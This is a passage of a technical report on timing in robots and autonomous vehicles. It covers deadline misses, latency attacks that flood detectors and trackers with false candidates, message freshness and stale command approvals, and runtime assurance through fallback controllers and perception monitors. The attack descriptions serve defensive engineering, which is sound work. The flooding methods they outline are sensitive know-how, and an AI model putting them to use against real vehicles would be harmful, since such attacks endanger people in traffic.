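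The worst order is to miss the first two commands, which increases the lean from 6 degrees to 7.2 and then 8.6. The next two commands arrive on time and reduce it to 4.3 and then 2.2. The lean stays below 10 degrees and ends the four cycles below 6, so the same argument applies to every later set of four cycles. If the robot missed three commands in a row, the lean would reach 10.4 degrees and the robot would fall.

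Limiting the average miss rate would not protect the robot. If it repeatedly misses three commands and then receives three on time, it misses half overall, which is no more than the constraint allows on average, but it falls during the first three misses. An overall miss rate, such as the 3.8% measured on the self-driving bus, therefore can't show that the misses are harmless.

In *Know the Unknowns*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) describe proofs of this form for more complicated machines. They look for a set of starting states from which the machine stays safe for K cycles and then returns to the set. Their first method needed assumptions that are sometimes hard to satisfy in practice and often gave overly cautious answers. A later method divides the possible states into a grid and checks which cells lead to which.

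These proofs also depend on what the machine does after it misses a deadline. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe two common choices, repeating the last command and sending zero. Sending zero releases the brakes if the car was braking hard, while repeating a sharp turn may take it off the road. The researchers also point out that the same miss can be harmless in steady driving and dangerous in an emergency manoeuvre, so they propose measuring how far misses can push a machine from its intended path.

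A constraint that keeps a robot upright may still be too loose to protect the people around it. Suppose the delivery robot takes an image every 100 milliseconds and needs another 150 to process it and engage the brakes. If a person appears just after an image, the robot responds after 250 milliseconds. If the robot drops a late result and starts again with the next image, it responds after 350, still within its 420-millisecond deadline. A second drop in a row would delay the response to 450 milliseconds, so the constraint in this case must rule out consecutive drops.

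Showing that the constraint will hold is difficult with learned components, because late results tend to occur several in a row when a scene is crowded. The proof for the balancing robot also assumed that every on-time command was correct, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

### Whether faster chips will solve the problem

Faster computers will probably make much of this obsolete. Xu, Tan and colleagues cut the time for π0.5 from 318 milliseconds to 44 on the same Jetson chip by using better software and less precise arithmetic. A robot that keeps the same model and task will benefit from every such improvement.

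But developers can also use the extra speed to run larger models. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated how quickly scaled-up versions of one model, π0, could run on the Jetson and on the B100, a powerful data-centre chip.

| Model size (parameters) | Answers per second, Jetson | Answers per second, B100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19 | 314 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 74 |
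| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | 40 |
| 81.3 billion | none given | 9.6 |

The largest model on the B100 is slower than the smallest on the Jetson. Giving a model more to remember also slows it. On the Jetson, letting the original model use images from 1,000 earlier moments raises the calculated time from 53 milliseconds to 768. These are best-case calculations, and the larger models are hypothetical, so the table shows how developers could use up the gains from faster hardware, not that they will. Black, Galliker and Levine expect the best models to grow as robot datasets grow.

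This is consistent with the finding that size explained little of the variation between existing models, because those models generate their actions in very different ways, while Jiang and colleagues enlarged a single design. A small model that reasons at length before every movement can still be slower than a large one that doesn't.

Faster hardware shortens only part of the delay, which also depends on software and the network. In Wen and colleagues' measurements, π0.5 with its standard software had a 99th-percentile time of 66 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre chip, and 61 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. With specialised software, the times fell to 18 milliseconds on the H100 and 33 on the consumer card. A robot using the H100 through a distant data centre would wait about 218 milliseconds in all. With that delay, π0.5 put the bowl on a slowly moving plate in 41.5% of simulated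 runs, compared with 95% for the consumer card over a nearby wireless connection.

Some of the speed-ups change what the robot does. In tests by Xu, Tan and colleagues, the least precise arithmetic altered the models' actions, and one software optimisation could reverse a command to open or close the gripper. A developer who speeds up a model in this way therefore has to retest its behaviour as well as its timing.

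## Attacks that exploit timing, and the time that security takes

Crowded scenes, busy processors and large models can make a machine respond late, and an attacker can cause the same delay deliberately. Engineers can guard against this, but checking a message or a command takes time, and the machine must still respond by the same deadline.

### Security requirements with a time limit

The delivery robot can brake for the person in the doorway only if it can rely on the messages between its parts. A brake command must be authentic, meaning that an authorised sender issued it, and it must arrive unaltered. *FogROS2-SGC* (2023) describes a system for connecting robots to cloud computers that guarantees the first with a digital signature and the second with a hash, a short code calculated from the message that no longer matches if anyone changes the message. The command must also be available,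 which here means that it arrives before the deadline, and fresh, meaning that it still fits the present situation.

A valid signature shows that a message is genuine and unaltered, but not how recent it is. An attacker could record the message "path clear" while the pavement is empty and resend it when the person steps out, and the signature would still be valid. The attacker could also delay a genuine message by half a second, which is longer than the robot's 0.42-second deadline. To detect either attack, the receiver has to know how old each message is.

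Timestamps can provide this if the clocks agree. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) show that if clocks may differ by up to ε and a command may be at most d old, the receiver should accept it only if its measured age is at most d − ε. One computer's clock in their experiments may have been off by about 55 milliseconds, more than half of a 100-millisecond age limit, while a Raspberry Pi's was within 33 microseconds.

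Intrusions also have to be detected and contained before the hazard develops. In an earlier example, a faulty motor controller drove the robot into the road from half a metre away in one second. An intruder could create the same hazard just as quickly by forging a command to accelerate at the same rate. The monitor in that example compared the motor's speed with the commanded speed. It would not detect the forgery, because the two speeds would match. The robot needs another check, such as whether the command came from its planner. With the same brakes, it has about half a second to detect the forgery if it is to stop within the second.

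### Slow without being wrong

A latency attack is meant to make a machine learning system answer late. Most research on attacks against machine learning instead concerns wrong answers, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces most latency attacks to software that does more work for some inputs than for others.

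Many object detectors first propose a large number of overlapping candidates, then compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. An image that makes the detector propose thousands of false candidates can slow it down even if it discards them all and reports the right objects. A monitor that checks only accuracy would then raise no alarm. Limits on network traffic don't help, because the image has an ordinary size and arrives at the ordinary rate.

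The tracker, which follows objects from one image to the next, has a similar weakness. It stores objects for some time after they are last detected, so false objects can accumulate. If it accepts 100 false objects per image and stores each for 30 images, it may have to compare 3,000 stored objects with every new detection. Some newer detectors have no separate step for removing duplicates, so an attack can't slow them by overloading that step. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can still use such a detector to overload the tracker that processes its output.

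Slowing one stage a great deal may hardly affect the whole machine. If the stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1),

provided that the stages run one after another and no backlog builds up. Suppose a car takes 200 milliseconds from camera to brakes, of which tracking takes 12, so f is 0.06. It has 450 milliseconds to respond to the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If tracking becomes 20 times slower, the car responds after 428 milliseconds, which is still in time. If tracking becomes 25 times slower, the car responds after 488 milliseconds and hits the pedestrian.

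### What attacks have achieved

Early studies, mostly from 2023 and 2024, showed that attacks that slow perception could work in simulated traffic. SlowTrack attacked the tracker by altering camera images, and SlowPerception projected patterns into the scene. In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, written in 2023, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised a detector's running time from about 0.1 seconds to 3 seconds. They simulated the effects at a junction with traffic lights, but switched off emergency collision avoidance in the other vehicles, which probably made crashes more likely.

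A later attack, CP-FREEZER, targeted cooperative perception, in which cars share sensor data by radio so that each can detect things hidden from its own sensors. The attacker sends data that the receiving car takes a very long time to combine with its own. The table gives the main results. Its first three rows use the results as Gu and colleagues report them in the survey.

| Attack | Reported effect | Setting |
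|---|---|---|
| SlowTrack | Camera system 28 times slower on average; about 95% of runs ended in a crash | Driving simulator |
| SlowPerception | Average delay of 2.5 s; 97% of runs ended in a collision | Projected patterns; collisions simulated |
| CP-FREEZER | More than 90 times slower; over 3 s per frame | Real vehicle test bed |
| TrackFlood, imperceptible changes | 1.09 to 1.47 times slower with a common tracker; no 33 ms deadline missed | Recorded images on an embedded computer |
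| TrackFlood, changes four times as strong | Up to 13.5 times slower; every 33 ms deadline missed in the worst cases | Recorded images on an embedded computer |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres in 3 seconds, so with the CP-FREEZER delay it could not stop for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The CP-FREEZER result is the only one in the table from a real vehicle system, although the test bed was not a car in public traffic. SlowTrack's 95% is a simulated crash rate, and the comparison figure of about 30% comes from earlier attacks, not from undisturbed driving.

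The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the equipment. In the original study, SlowTrack made the tracking stage 454 times slower on average. On a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer for robots and vehicles, it raised tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, about 43 times. It also reduced a tracking accuracy score from 57 to 1, where the maximum is 100.

Another attack shows the same conflict between causing delay and staying hidden. Its most aggressive version raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, but total processing time on a desktop graphics processor rose only from 15 to 41 milliseconds, and the detector found just 18% of the objects it had found before. A milder version preserved 64% of them, but processing time stayed within the researchers' limit of 30 milliseconds.

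Attackers may also struggle to reuse the older methods. An independent evaluation called EVADE tested four attacks on duplicate removal, using 15 models from one family of detectors. The attacks didn't carry over between model versions or sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the target used. EVADE also calculated that when duplicate removal runs on a graphics processor, the attacks could not produce enough candidates to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. These results are little evidence about trackers or cooperative perception, where the delays come from other stages.

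### Defences and the objects they discard

One defence is to train the detector on attack images so that it proposes fewer false candidates. On a smaller Jetson computer, this training raised the processing rate under attack from 13 images a second to 43, or from 77 milliseconds per image to 23. That would restore real-time operation against the attacks tested, but training can't guarantee a maximum processing time under a new attack.

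Altering each image before the detector processes it has a similar weakness. In one test, unpredictable resizing cut the time for duplicate removal by 90%. But in a related setting, where a device sends difficult images to a cloud computer, attackers who accounted for the defence defeated all 12 image-processing methods tested.

A cap on the number of candidates doesn't need to recognise an attack, but it has to come before the slow step. EVADE limited one detector to ten reported objects, and the attacks then yielded six to eight objects instead of 152 to 300. The software applied the limit after comparing the candidates, though, so duplicate removal could still take just as long. The limit reduced the work only for later stages, and even there the tracker could keep accumulating false objects from one image to the next.

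*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts the cap inside the tracker. It limits how many remembered objects and new detections enter each comparison, and removes objects that look false. On the Jetson AGX Orin, it reduced tracking time under the SlowTrack attack from 140 to 6.3 milliseconds, while adding about 1 millisecond per image. The share of images that took longer than 50 milliseconds fell from 100% to 0.7%. At 20 images a second, that is still about one slow image every seven seconds.

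TrackShield keeps the tracker responsive under attack but doesn't restore its accuracy. In normal operation it lowered accuracy by about one point, while its most aggressive setting reduced the score from 57 to 15. On a tracker that also compares objects by appearance, tracking took almost 11 seconds under attack, nearly all of it spent on a step before the cap. The researchers didn't test an attacker who had adapted to the defence. Zonghua Gu is first author on both the TrackShield paper and the survey that recommends this type of cap, so the survey's support is not independent.

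Caps can discard real objects too. The TrackFlood paper tested a cap between the detector and the tracker that almost removed the slowdown, but with one detector it let through only 42% of the detections from unaltered images. Suppose a car keeps the 40 candidates with the highest confidence scores and reaches a crossing with 60 people. It drops the 20 with the lowest scores, who may well include a child half hidden behind a parked car. An attacker could also fill the list with false objects that score higher than the child, so that perception would finish on time but miss the child.

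A watchdog is a timer, separate from the software it supervises, that stops a job when its time runs out. If the watchdog stops perception after 100 milliseconds, the car detects the failure sooner than if it had waited 3 seconds, but it still hasn't located the child. The next image may contain the same attack, so the watchdog has to trigger a safe fallback, not just another attempt. An attacker who only wants to stop the car could exploit that fallback.

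These defences can also move the problem elsewhere. In one test of several models working in sequence, a system under attack with protections including queue limits either processed almost nothing, with throughput falling from 0.578 inputs a second to 0.006, or discarded 96.7% of its data. Gu and colleagues found no defence that researchers had shown to limit delay all the way from input to final outcome.

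### Authentication and intrusion checks use the same time

Cryptography delays every message a little. ROS 2 robots can protect their messages with DDS Security, which authenticates and encrypts messages between programs, and with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel between computers. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that in tests with a million messages, the average delay with both was about 4.19 times the delay with neither.

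*Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that security adds a fixed overhead to each message, so it slows short messages proportionally more than long ones. This is a drawback for robots, whose motor commands are short and frequent. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), control messages in four-legged robots run at 100 to 1,000 a second, which leaves 1 to 10 milliseconds for each control cycle. Guaranteeing delivery as well as security adds more overhead to each message.

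Suppose an unprotected message takes 0.2 milliseconds and each cycle needs two, one carrying a sensor reading and one a command. (The 0.2 milliseconds is an assumption, and the table applies the measured factor of 4.19 to it.)

| | No protection | DDS Security and VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages | 0.40 ms | 1.68 ms |
| Left for computing in a 10 ms cycle | 9.60 ms | 8.32 ms |
| Left for computing in a 1 ms cycle | 0.60 ms | none; 0.68 ms late |

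The slower loop has ample time for the added delay, but the faster one runs out of time before it has calculated anything. A designer would probably not run a VPN between a robot's own leg and its computer, so the real delay there should be shorter. But the factor is an average, and some messages will take longer. When the delivery robot responds to the person in the doorway, the extra 1.28 milliseconds adds only about 2 millimetres of travel, so lack of time is a poor reason to leave its brake commands unprotected.

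Many cars connect their control units with CAN, a shared cable on which every unit receives every message. *SecCAN* (2025) points out that CAN has no built-in way to verify a sender. Machine-learning intrusion detectors usually start only after the whole message has arrived and a processor has read it. SecCAN builds the detector into the communication chip, which examines the message while it is still arriving. In tests, this added no delay even at the highest CAN data rates.

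*CAN Disabler* (2026) describes a filter in each unit's communication chip that blocks message types the unit isn't permitted to send and limits how often it can send the rest, for example to once every 2 milliseconds. The filter adds a delay that is short compared with the interval between messages. It would stop a hijacked entertainment system from sending brake commands or flooding the cable. A hijacked brake controller could still send false brake data at the permitted rate, so another check would have to catch the false data before the car responded dangerously.

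### When an approval goes stale

A command can become unsafe before the machine carries it out, even if it came from a trusted sender and passed every check. D'Agati and colleagues describe an assembly station where a language-model planner decides to restart a conveyor. The planner takes about a second, and the command may then wait for a person to confirm it. If an operator pauses the line in the meantime to clear a jam, the approved command could start the conveyor while the operator's hands are in it.

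D'Agati and colleagues tested where the last check on a command should take place. A software controller held the true state of the line and ran its program every 10 milliseconds, while a separate service checked commands against a copy of that state. The researchers paused the line shortly after submitting each command. When the service made the last check, 567 of 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line, compared with none of 1,100 when the controller made the check in the same cycle as the action.

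The researchers chose when to pause the line, so the results don't mean that half of a factory's commands would go wrong. The length of the unprotected interval is more informative. On the main test network, at least half of the pauses escaped the check if they came 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command. The same happened at 20 to 40 milliseconds over a local wireless network, and from 160 milliseconds onwards over a long-distance link. A second software controller gave similar results. About one in six unsafe commands took effect without the final check, and none of 180 did with it. No test involved a physical plant.

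A check of the current state can still miss an interruption that has already ended. For example, someone may open a guard door, reach in and close it again while a command is waiting. When the researchers paused the line and then resumed it, the controller found it running and carried out 285 of 1,000 commands approved before the interruption. To prevent this, the controller can give its state a version number that increases with every change, and refuse any command approved under an older number. With this rule, the controller refused all 1,000 commands.

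The version number must increase only when something the command depends on changes. If it increases with every change in the factory cell, irrelevant sensor readings cancel valid commands. The chance of this is roughly the number of changes per second multiplied by the time between the two checks. On a Raspberry Pi, that time was 8.6 milliseconds, so 100 changes a second should cancel about 86% of valid commands, but the measured figure was 99%. When the version number tracked only the values the command used, unrelated changes cancelled no valid commands.

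Validating a command took about 6 milliseconds on the small computers tested, more than half of the controller's 10-millisecond cycle. A restart command can wait for this check, but D'Agati and colleagues let commands to stop the line skip it, and leave emergency stops to separate safety equipment. A stop must also cancel earlier commands that are still pending. The system released 238 of 330 restart commands after a stop without this rule, and none with it.

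How often approvals go stale depends on how long they wait, and at least as much on how the plant schedules its decisions. In one factory's records, fewer than 1% of decisions became outdated within a minute, unless they were made at the moment a machine became idle. After an hour, 5% to 43% were outdated, depending on the scheduling. An age limit on commands would catch many of these, but when the network delay in the experiments exceeded the limit, the system also refused valid commands. The researchers assumed that nobody was acting maliciously, but an attacker who could delay messages beyond the limit could keep the line from restarting without forging any commands.

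## Monitoring at run time and switching to a safe fallback

The factory controller in D'Agati and colleagues' tests could reject an outdated restart command without information about how the language model had planned it. Similarly, engineers can use runtime assurance to guard against a learned controller's mistakes. A small, separate program checks each command just before it takes effect, and a simpler controller takes over if the command would be dangerous.

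*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes the Simplex architecture as one of the most popular forms of this approach and compares it to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. The delivery robot could use the architecture as follows.

1. Ten times a second, a learned controller proposes a speed and a steering angle. Nobody has verified this controller.
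2. A runtime monitor measures the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person.
3. A switching rule determines whether the fallback controller could still stop the robot in time if the robot followed the proposed command until the next check. If so, the command goes to the motors.
4. If not, the fallback controller takes over. All it does is brake in a straight line, so engineers can verify it thoroughly.

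The learned controller gets control back only after a delay, because otherwise the robot might switch back and forth between controllers several times a second. Musau and colleagues required 30 safe proposals in a row, which took 1.5 seconds.

The proof of safety covers only the monitor, the rule and the fallback. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the proof therefore gets no harder as the learned controller grows, and that developers can update the controller without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers still need some confidence in the learned controller. A robot whose fallback takes over every few seconds may be safe,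 but it will do little useful work.

### Switching while braking can still work

The switching rule must trigger early enough for the fallback to succeed, even after any delay in switching. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 mph two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash.

Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second, and detection and switching take 0.45 seconds, including the wait for the next check and the time the brakes need to engage. The robot covers 0.68 metres during this delay. It then brakes at 2 m/s², which takes another 0.75 seconds and 0.56 metres, so it travels 1.24 metres in 1.2 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.92 metres in the same time. The switch must therefore begin while they are at least 3.16 metres apart. As a formula, with L for the delay,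 a for the braking, and v_r and v_h for the speeds of the robot and the person,

S = (v_r + v_h)·L + v_r²/(2a) + v_h·v_r/a.

This resembles the protective distance that standards require around industrial robots.

A rule that left out the 0.45 seconds would not trigger braking until the gap was 1.76 metres. Only 0.37 metres would remain when the brakes engaged, and the robot would hit the person at about 1.25 metres per second, not much below its original speed.

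With this delay, no switching rule could have prevented contact with the person in the doorway, because the robot needed 1.24 metres to stop and had only 1.2. It could have stopped in time if it had approached the doorway at 1.45 metres per second.

In *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025), the fallback takes over at an inner boundary set at a fixed fraction of the real safety limit. The gap between the two allows for delays in computing, communication, sampling and the actuators. Designers still have to choose a fraction that covers the machine's longest possible delay.

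### Calculating the safe region in advance

Engineers can calculate the boundary before deployment and store it in the robot. If the fallback only has to brake, a short table is enough. This table uses the delay, braking and walking speed from the example.

| Robot's speed | Gap at which the fallback must take over |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.41 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.22 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 3.16 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 4.22 m |

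Looking up a stored distance takes almost no time, but the distances are safe only while their assumptions hold. If ice halves the braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 4.92 metres at 1.5 metres per second, and it would switch much too late if it relied on the table. Mao and colleagues make the same objection to fallbacks in general, since a proof based on a model of the machine may not hold in conditions such as freezing rain.

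A fallback that steers needs a region with more dimensions. Suppose the robot is e metres to one side of its path and points θ radians away from the path's direction. Engineers might prove that the fallback always brings the robot back if

(e/0.5)² + (θ/0.6)² ≤ 1.

With illustrative numbers, a robot that is 0.3 metres from its path and misaligned with it by 0.3 radians scores 0.61, so the learned controller may continue. At 0.4 metres and 0.4 radians, the score is 1.08 and the fallback takes over. The formula gives the same score whether the robot is pointing away from the path or already heading back to it, so some switches are unnecessary. A tilted ellipse would fit the true boundary better, but that boundary may not be an ellipse.

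In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this waste by doing more of the work beforehand. They first prove that the fallback is stable in a small core region, then calculate which states further out lead into it. They repeat this for different operating conditions, and the robot assembles the region that applies to its current situation. It can also choose between several fallback controllers.

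In tests on a wheeled robot with a learned path-following controller, the switching check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is still less than 10% of the control period. The safe region was based on how far the robot strayed from its path, so the results don't show how well the method would protect a person who steps onto that path.

### Predicting possible positions during operation

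While it is moving, a robot can also work out where it and everyone nearby could be in the next second or so, which is called online reachability analysis. The prediction must cover at least the time the fallback needs, which is 1.2 seconds for the delivery robot. In that time, the robot would travel 1.8 metres at its current speed, and the person could walk up to 1.92 metres towards it. The robot may therefore continue if they are 4 metres apart, but at 3.7 metres they could meet, so the fallback takes over. This is earlier than the 3.16 metres in the table because the prediction assumes that the robot doesn't brake.

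Musau and colleagues tried this on F1/10 cars, which are one-tenth scale, at up to 1.5 metres per second. Every 50 milliseconds, a program predicted the car's possible positions for the next second and enclosed them in boxes. If a box touched a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted position, the fallback took over. The boxes always contained every position the model allowed, but they were often too large. When time remained, the program halved its time steps and repeated the calculation to get a tighter fit.

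The program normally had 25 milliseconds for each check, and Musau and colleagues also tested a 10-millisecond limit. The table gives their results at 1 metre per second, and each row covers 30 one-minute runs.

| Computer | Time allowed | Average time | Longest time in a run, on average | Late checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 ms | 6.9 ms | 11.1 ms | 0.27% |
| Laptop | 25 ms | 14.9 ms | 28.4 ms | 2.83% |
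| Jetson TX2 | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
| Jetson TX2 | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

At 20 checks a second, 2.83% is about one late check every two seconds. Most of these probably still finished within the 50-millisecond control period, but a few may not have, because the longest times on the car's Jetson computer varied so much between runs. The computers ran ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee deadlines, and the program always finished any check it started.

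The effect on safety was mixed. In simulation, Musau and colleagues drove the cars five times in each of 12 combinations of speed, traffic and obstacles.

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the centre line | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Learned, steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

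Simplex clearly helped the two controllers that crashed most, but the third controller did slightly worse with it. All ten of that controller's collisions happened at the lowest speed and with the same number of cars. The fallback was a slower version of the gap-following program, and nobody had formally verified it. It drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second among cars travelling at 0.5, which may have contributed to the collisions. The prediction also assumed that other cars would keep their speed and direction.

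Predicting further ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, but the fallback then took over much more often. Uncertainty also makes the fallback take over more often. When the car had to estimate its own position, the main controller drove 77% of the time if the program had exact values for the car's characteristics, but only 1.6% of the time if those values could be off by 45%.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

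Simplex replaces the learned controller's command entirely. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a number h that is positive while the machine can still stay safe and negative once it can't. For the delivery robot, leaving out the delay for now, h can be the gap to the person minus the distance needed to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, that is the gap minus 1.76 metres. A safety filter then changes a command only if h would shrink too fast, according to the rule

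rate of change of h ≥ −γh.

The designer chooses γ, which sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room. Suppose γ is 1 per second. At a gap of 4.86 metres, h is 3.1 metres and may shrink by 3.1 metres per second. The robot and the person are approaching each other at that rate, so the robot may hold its speed. At 3.31 metres, h may shrink only half as fast, and the filter makes the robot brake at 1 m/s² or more. At 1.76 metres, the robot has to brake fully. A delay of 0.45 seconds adds about 1.4 metres to each of these distances.

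The filter can change a command only when it runs a check, so the robot carries out the last command until the next one. This matters most when γ is large. With γ at 20 per second and h at 0.2 metres, the rule lets h shrink by 4 metres per second, so the robot may hold its speed. By the next check, 100 milliseconds later, h has fallen by 0.31 metres to −0.11 metres, and the robot can no longer stop in time. Subtracting 0.31 metres from h before applying the rule prevents this for any γ, provided the robot doesn't speed up between checks. If the learned controller can accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter has to subtract 0.47 metres instead.

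Hobbs and colleagues value these filters for their smooth, minimal corrections. Jäger and colleagues, who propose an alternative, object that constructing h for a complicated machine is an open problem, and that the filter may have to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, with no firm limit on how long that takes. They add that there may be no permitted command that satisfies all the rules, and that small changes near the boundary can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

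### Checking learned perception

All of these rules depend on knowing where the person is. If that information comes from a neural network, the network needs a monitor too. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that because the correct output isn't available during operation, a monitor has to look for indirect signs of error, such as disagreement between sensors, physically impossible movement, objects that vanish from one image to the next, or unusual activity inside the network.

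The network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether its output is correct. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It labelled about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence score of at least 0.95.

Cheng and colleagues stress that a monitor also has to raise the alarm soon enough. If it needs three images to detect an error and the camera takes ten a second, the robot and the person get another 0.93 metres closer in those 0.3 seconds.

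Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, built a monitor from two simple checks. One compares the reported objects with raw lidar measurements, and the other tests whether each object's movement is physically possible. To test the monitor, they inserted errors into correct lists of objects, mostly in a driving simulator. With map cells half a metre wide, it caught over 90% of position errors larger than 0.7 metres. It also caught brief speed errors above 2 metres per second, but lasting ones only above 6. Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of 3 metres per second dangerous, so the monitor would miss some dangerous errors if they persisted.

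On a low-power processor of a type that could be safety-certified, the lidar check took 18 milliseconds on average and the movement check took 13. The movement check may also need a second measurement, which arrives 50 to 100 milliseconds later, so waiting for data can take longer than computing.

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone monitored a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo, in simulation. Their monitor compared the objects reported by the camera, the lidar, the radar and the software that combines their outputs. In 93% of cases, the best version correctly determined whether something was wrong. Most versions caught over 80% of the faults, and over 90% of their alarms were genuine. All but one of the methods took less than 4 milliseconds.

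In one test, the camera missed a deer crossing the road, but the radar detected it. The disagreement triggered an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision. A deer that leaps out from behind a parked truck would leave much less time, however good the monitor was.

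### Waiting for confirmation

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row before the fallback takes over. Buerkle and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate below 0.5% for the movement check. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor makes ten checks a second and gives a false warning in 0.5% of them. The table assumes that false warnings are independent.

| Warnings required in a row | Average time between false alarms | Gap at which the first warning must come |
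|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 3.16 m |
| 2 | 67 minutes | 3.47 m |
| 3 | 9 days | 3.78 m |

On these figures, waiting for a second warning is well worth the extra 0.31 metres, but the benefit is much smaller if false warnings cluster, as missed detections do, and they may well. If each false warning has a 50% chance of recurring in the next check, false alarms occur about every 40 seconds when the robot waits for two warnings and every 80 seconds when it waits for three, while the added distance stays the same.

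Confirmation can also delay a genuine alarm further. A monitor that detects a real hazard in 90% of checks gives two warnings in a row only 81% of the time, again assuming independence. Otherwise, the robot has to wait for at least one more check. A one-second delay like the one Uber built into its test cars would increase the required gap from 3.16 to 6.26 metres.

Giving a monitor more information can work better than making it wait longer. When Antonante and colleagues' monitor compared two successive moments as well as different sensors, the best method correctly identified which output was faulty about 97% of the time, up from about 90%. A designer can also make the first response mild. The robot might slow from 1.5 to 1 metre per second after one warning and stop after the second. At the lower speed it needs a gap of 2.22 metres instead of 3.16, and a false warning delays it only a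 little.

### When the monitor relies on the perception it guards

The main objection to runtime assurance is that the monitor often gets its information from the component it is supposed to check. If the robot's network misses the person in the doorway and the monitor uses the same list of objects, the monitor will calculate the stopping distance correctly but treat the pavement as empty. Musau and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that their car had accurate positions and speeds for the other cars. A proof based on that assumption does not cover a car that the sensors have missed.

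An obvious remedy is to give the monitor a separate sensor and a simpler method. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier system called Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar program looks for obstacles that the learned software has missed. It doesn't classify them, because the car has to avoid an obstacle whatever it is. The program is certain to detect an object at distance x if the object's height y satisfies

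y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program.

This limit also determines a safe speed. As an illustration, suppose k is 0.02, b is 0.1 metres, and the car has a delay of 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². The program is then certain to detect an object 30 centimetres high, such as a person lying in the road, from 10 metres away, and the car could stop within that distance from about 36 km/h. The program is certain to detect a child one metre tall from 45 metres away, which allows about 83 km/h. The designer has to decide which of these objects the guarantee should cover.

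Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and it may stop for things that aren't in the car's way. Synergistic Simplex first reports to the learned software which limit its plan would break and requests a new plan, then brakes if the new plan is also unsafe. The switching distance has to allow for the time this second attempt takes. The safety program may also use the learned lane detector to determine whether an obstacle is in the car's lane.

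Bansal and colleagues prove that this is safe under stated conditions. They count the lane detector as independent of the learned obstacle detector if neither uses the other's output. But both detectors may use the same camera, so glare could make both fail at once. A designer would have to rule out such shared causes before relying on the proof. Lui Sha introduced the Simplex architecture and co-wrote both this paper and *Real-DRL*, so neither paper is an independent assessment of the architecture.

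Separate sensors also help only where their fields of view overlap. In Antonante and colleagues' deer test, the deer moved out of the radar's view for a few metres while the camera and the lidar software both missed it. The monitor found no disagreement and withdrew its alarm. Since the deer might still have been on the road, the monitor could have kept the alarm active until a sensor confirmed that the road was clear. A vehicle with such a monitor would probably stop for some obstacles that had already gone.

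*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that also relies on learned perception. A pretrained network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far that list is from the lists for reference images. In one example, a robot was supposed to leave an object alone, and the limit was 0.409. The distance rose from 0.327 to 0.403 and then to 0.427, when the gripper had closed on the object and the monitor raised the alarm. This method can monitor conditions that are hard to express as speeds and physical distances. But the engineers set the limit using earlier images, and its statistical guarantee holds only if new images resemble them. The simple lidar check is more convincing for protecting people because it doesn't depend on what a network has learned.

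### Fallbacks that cause harm

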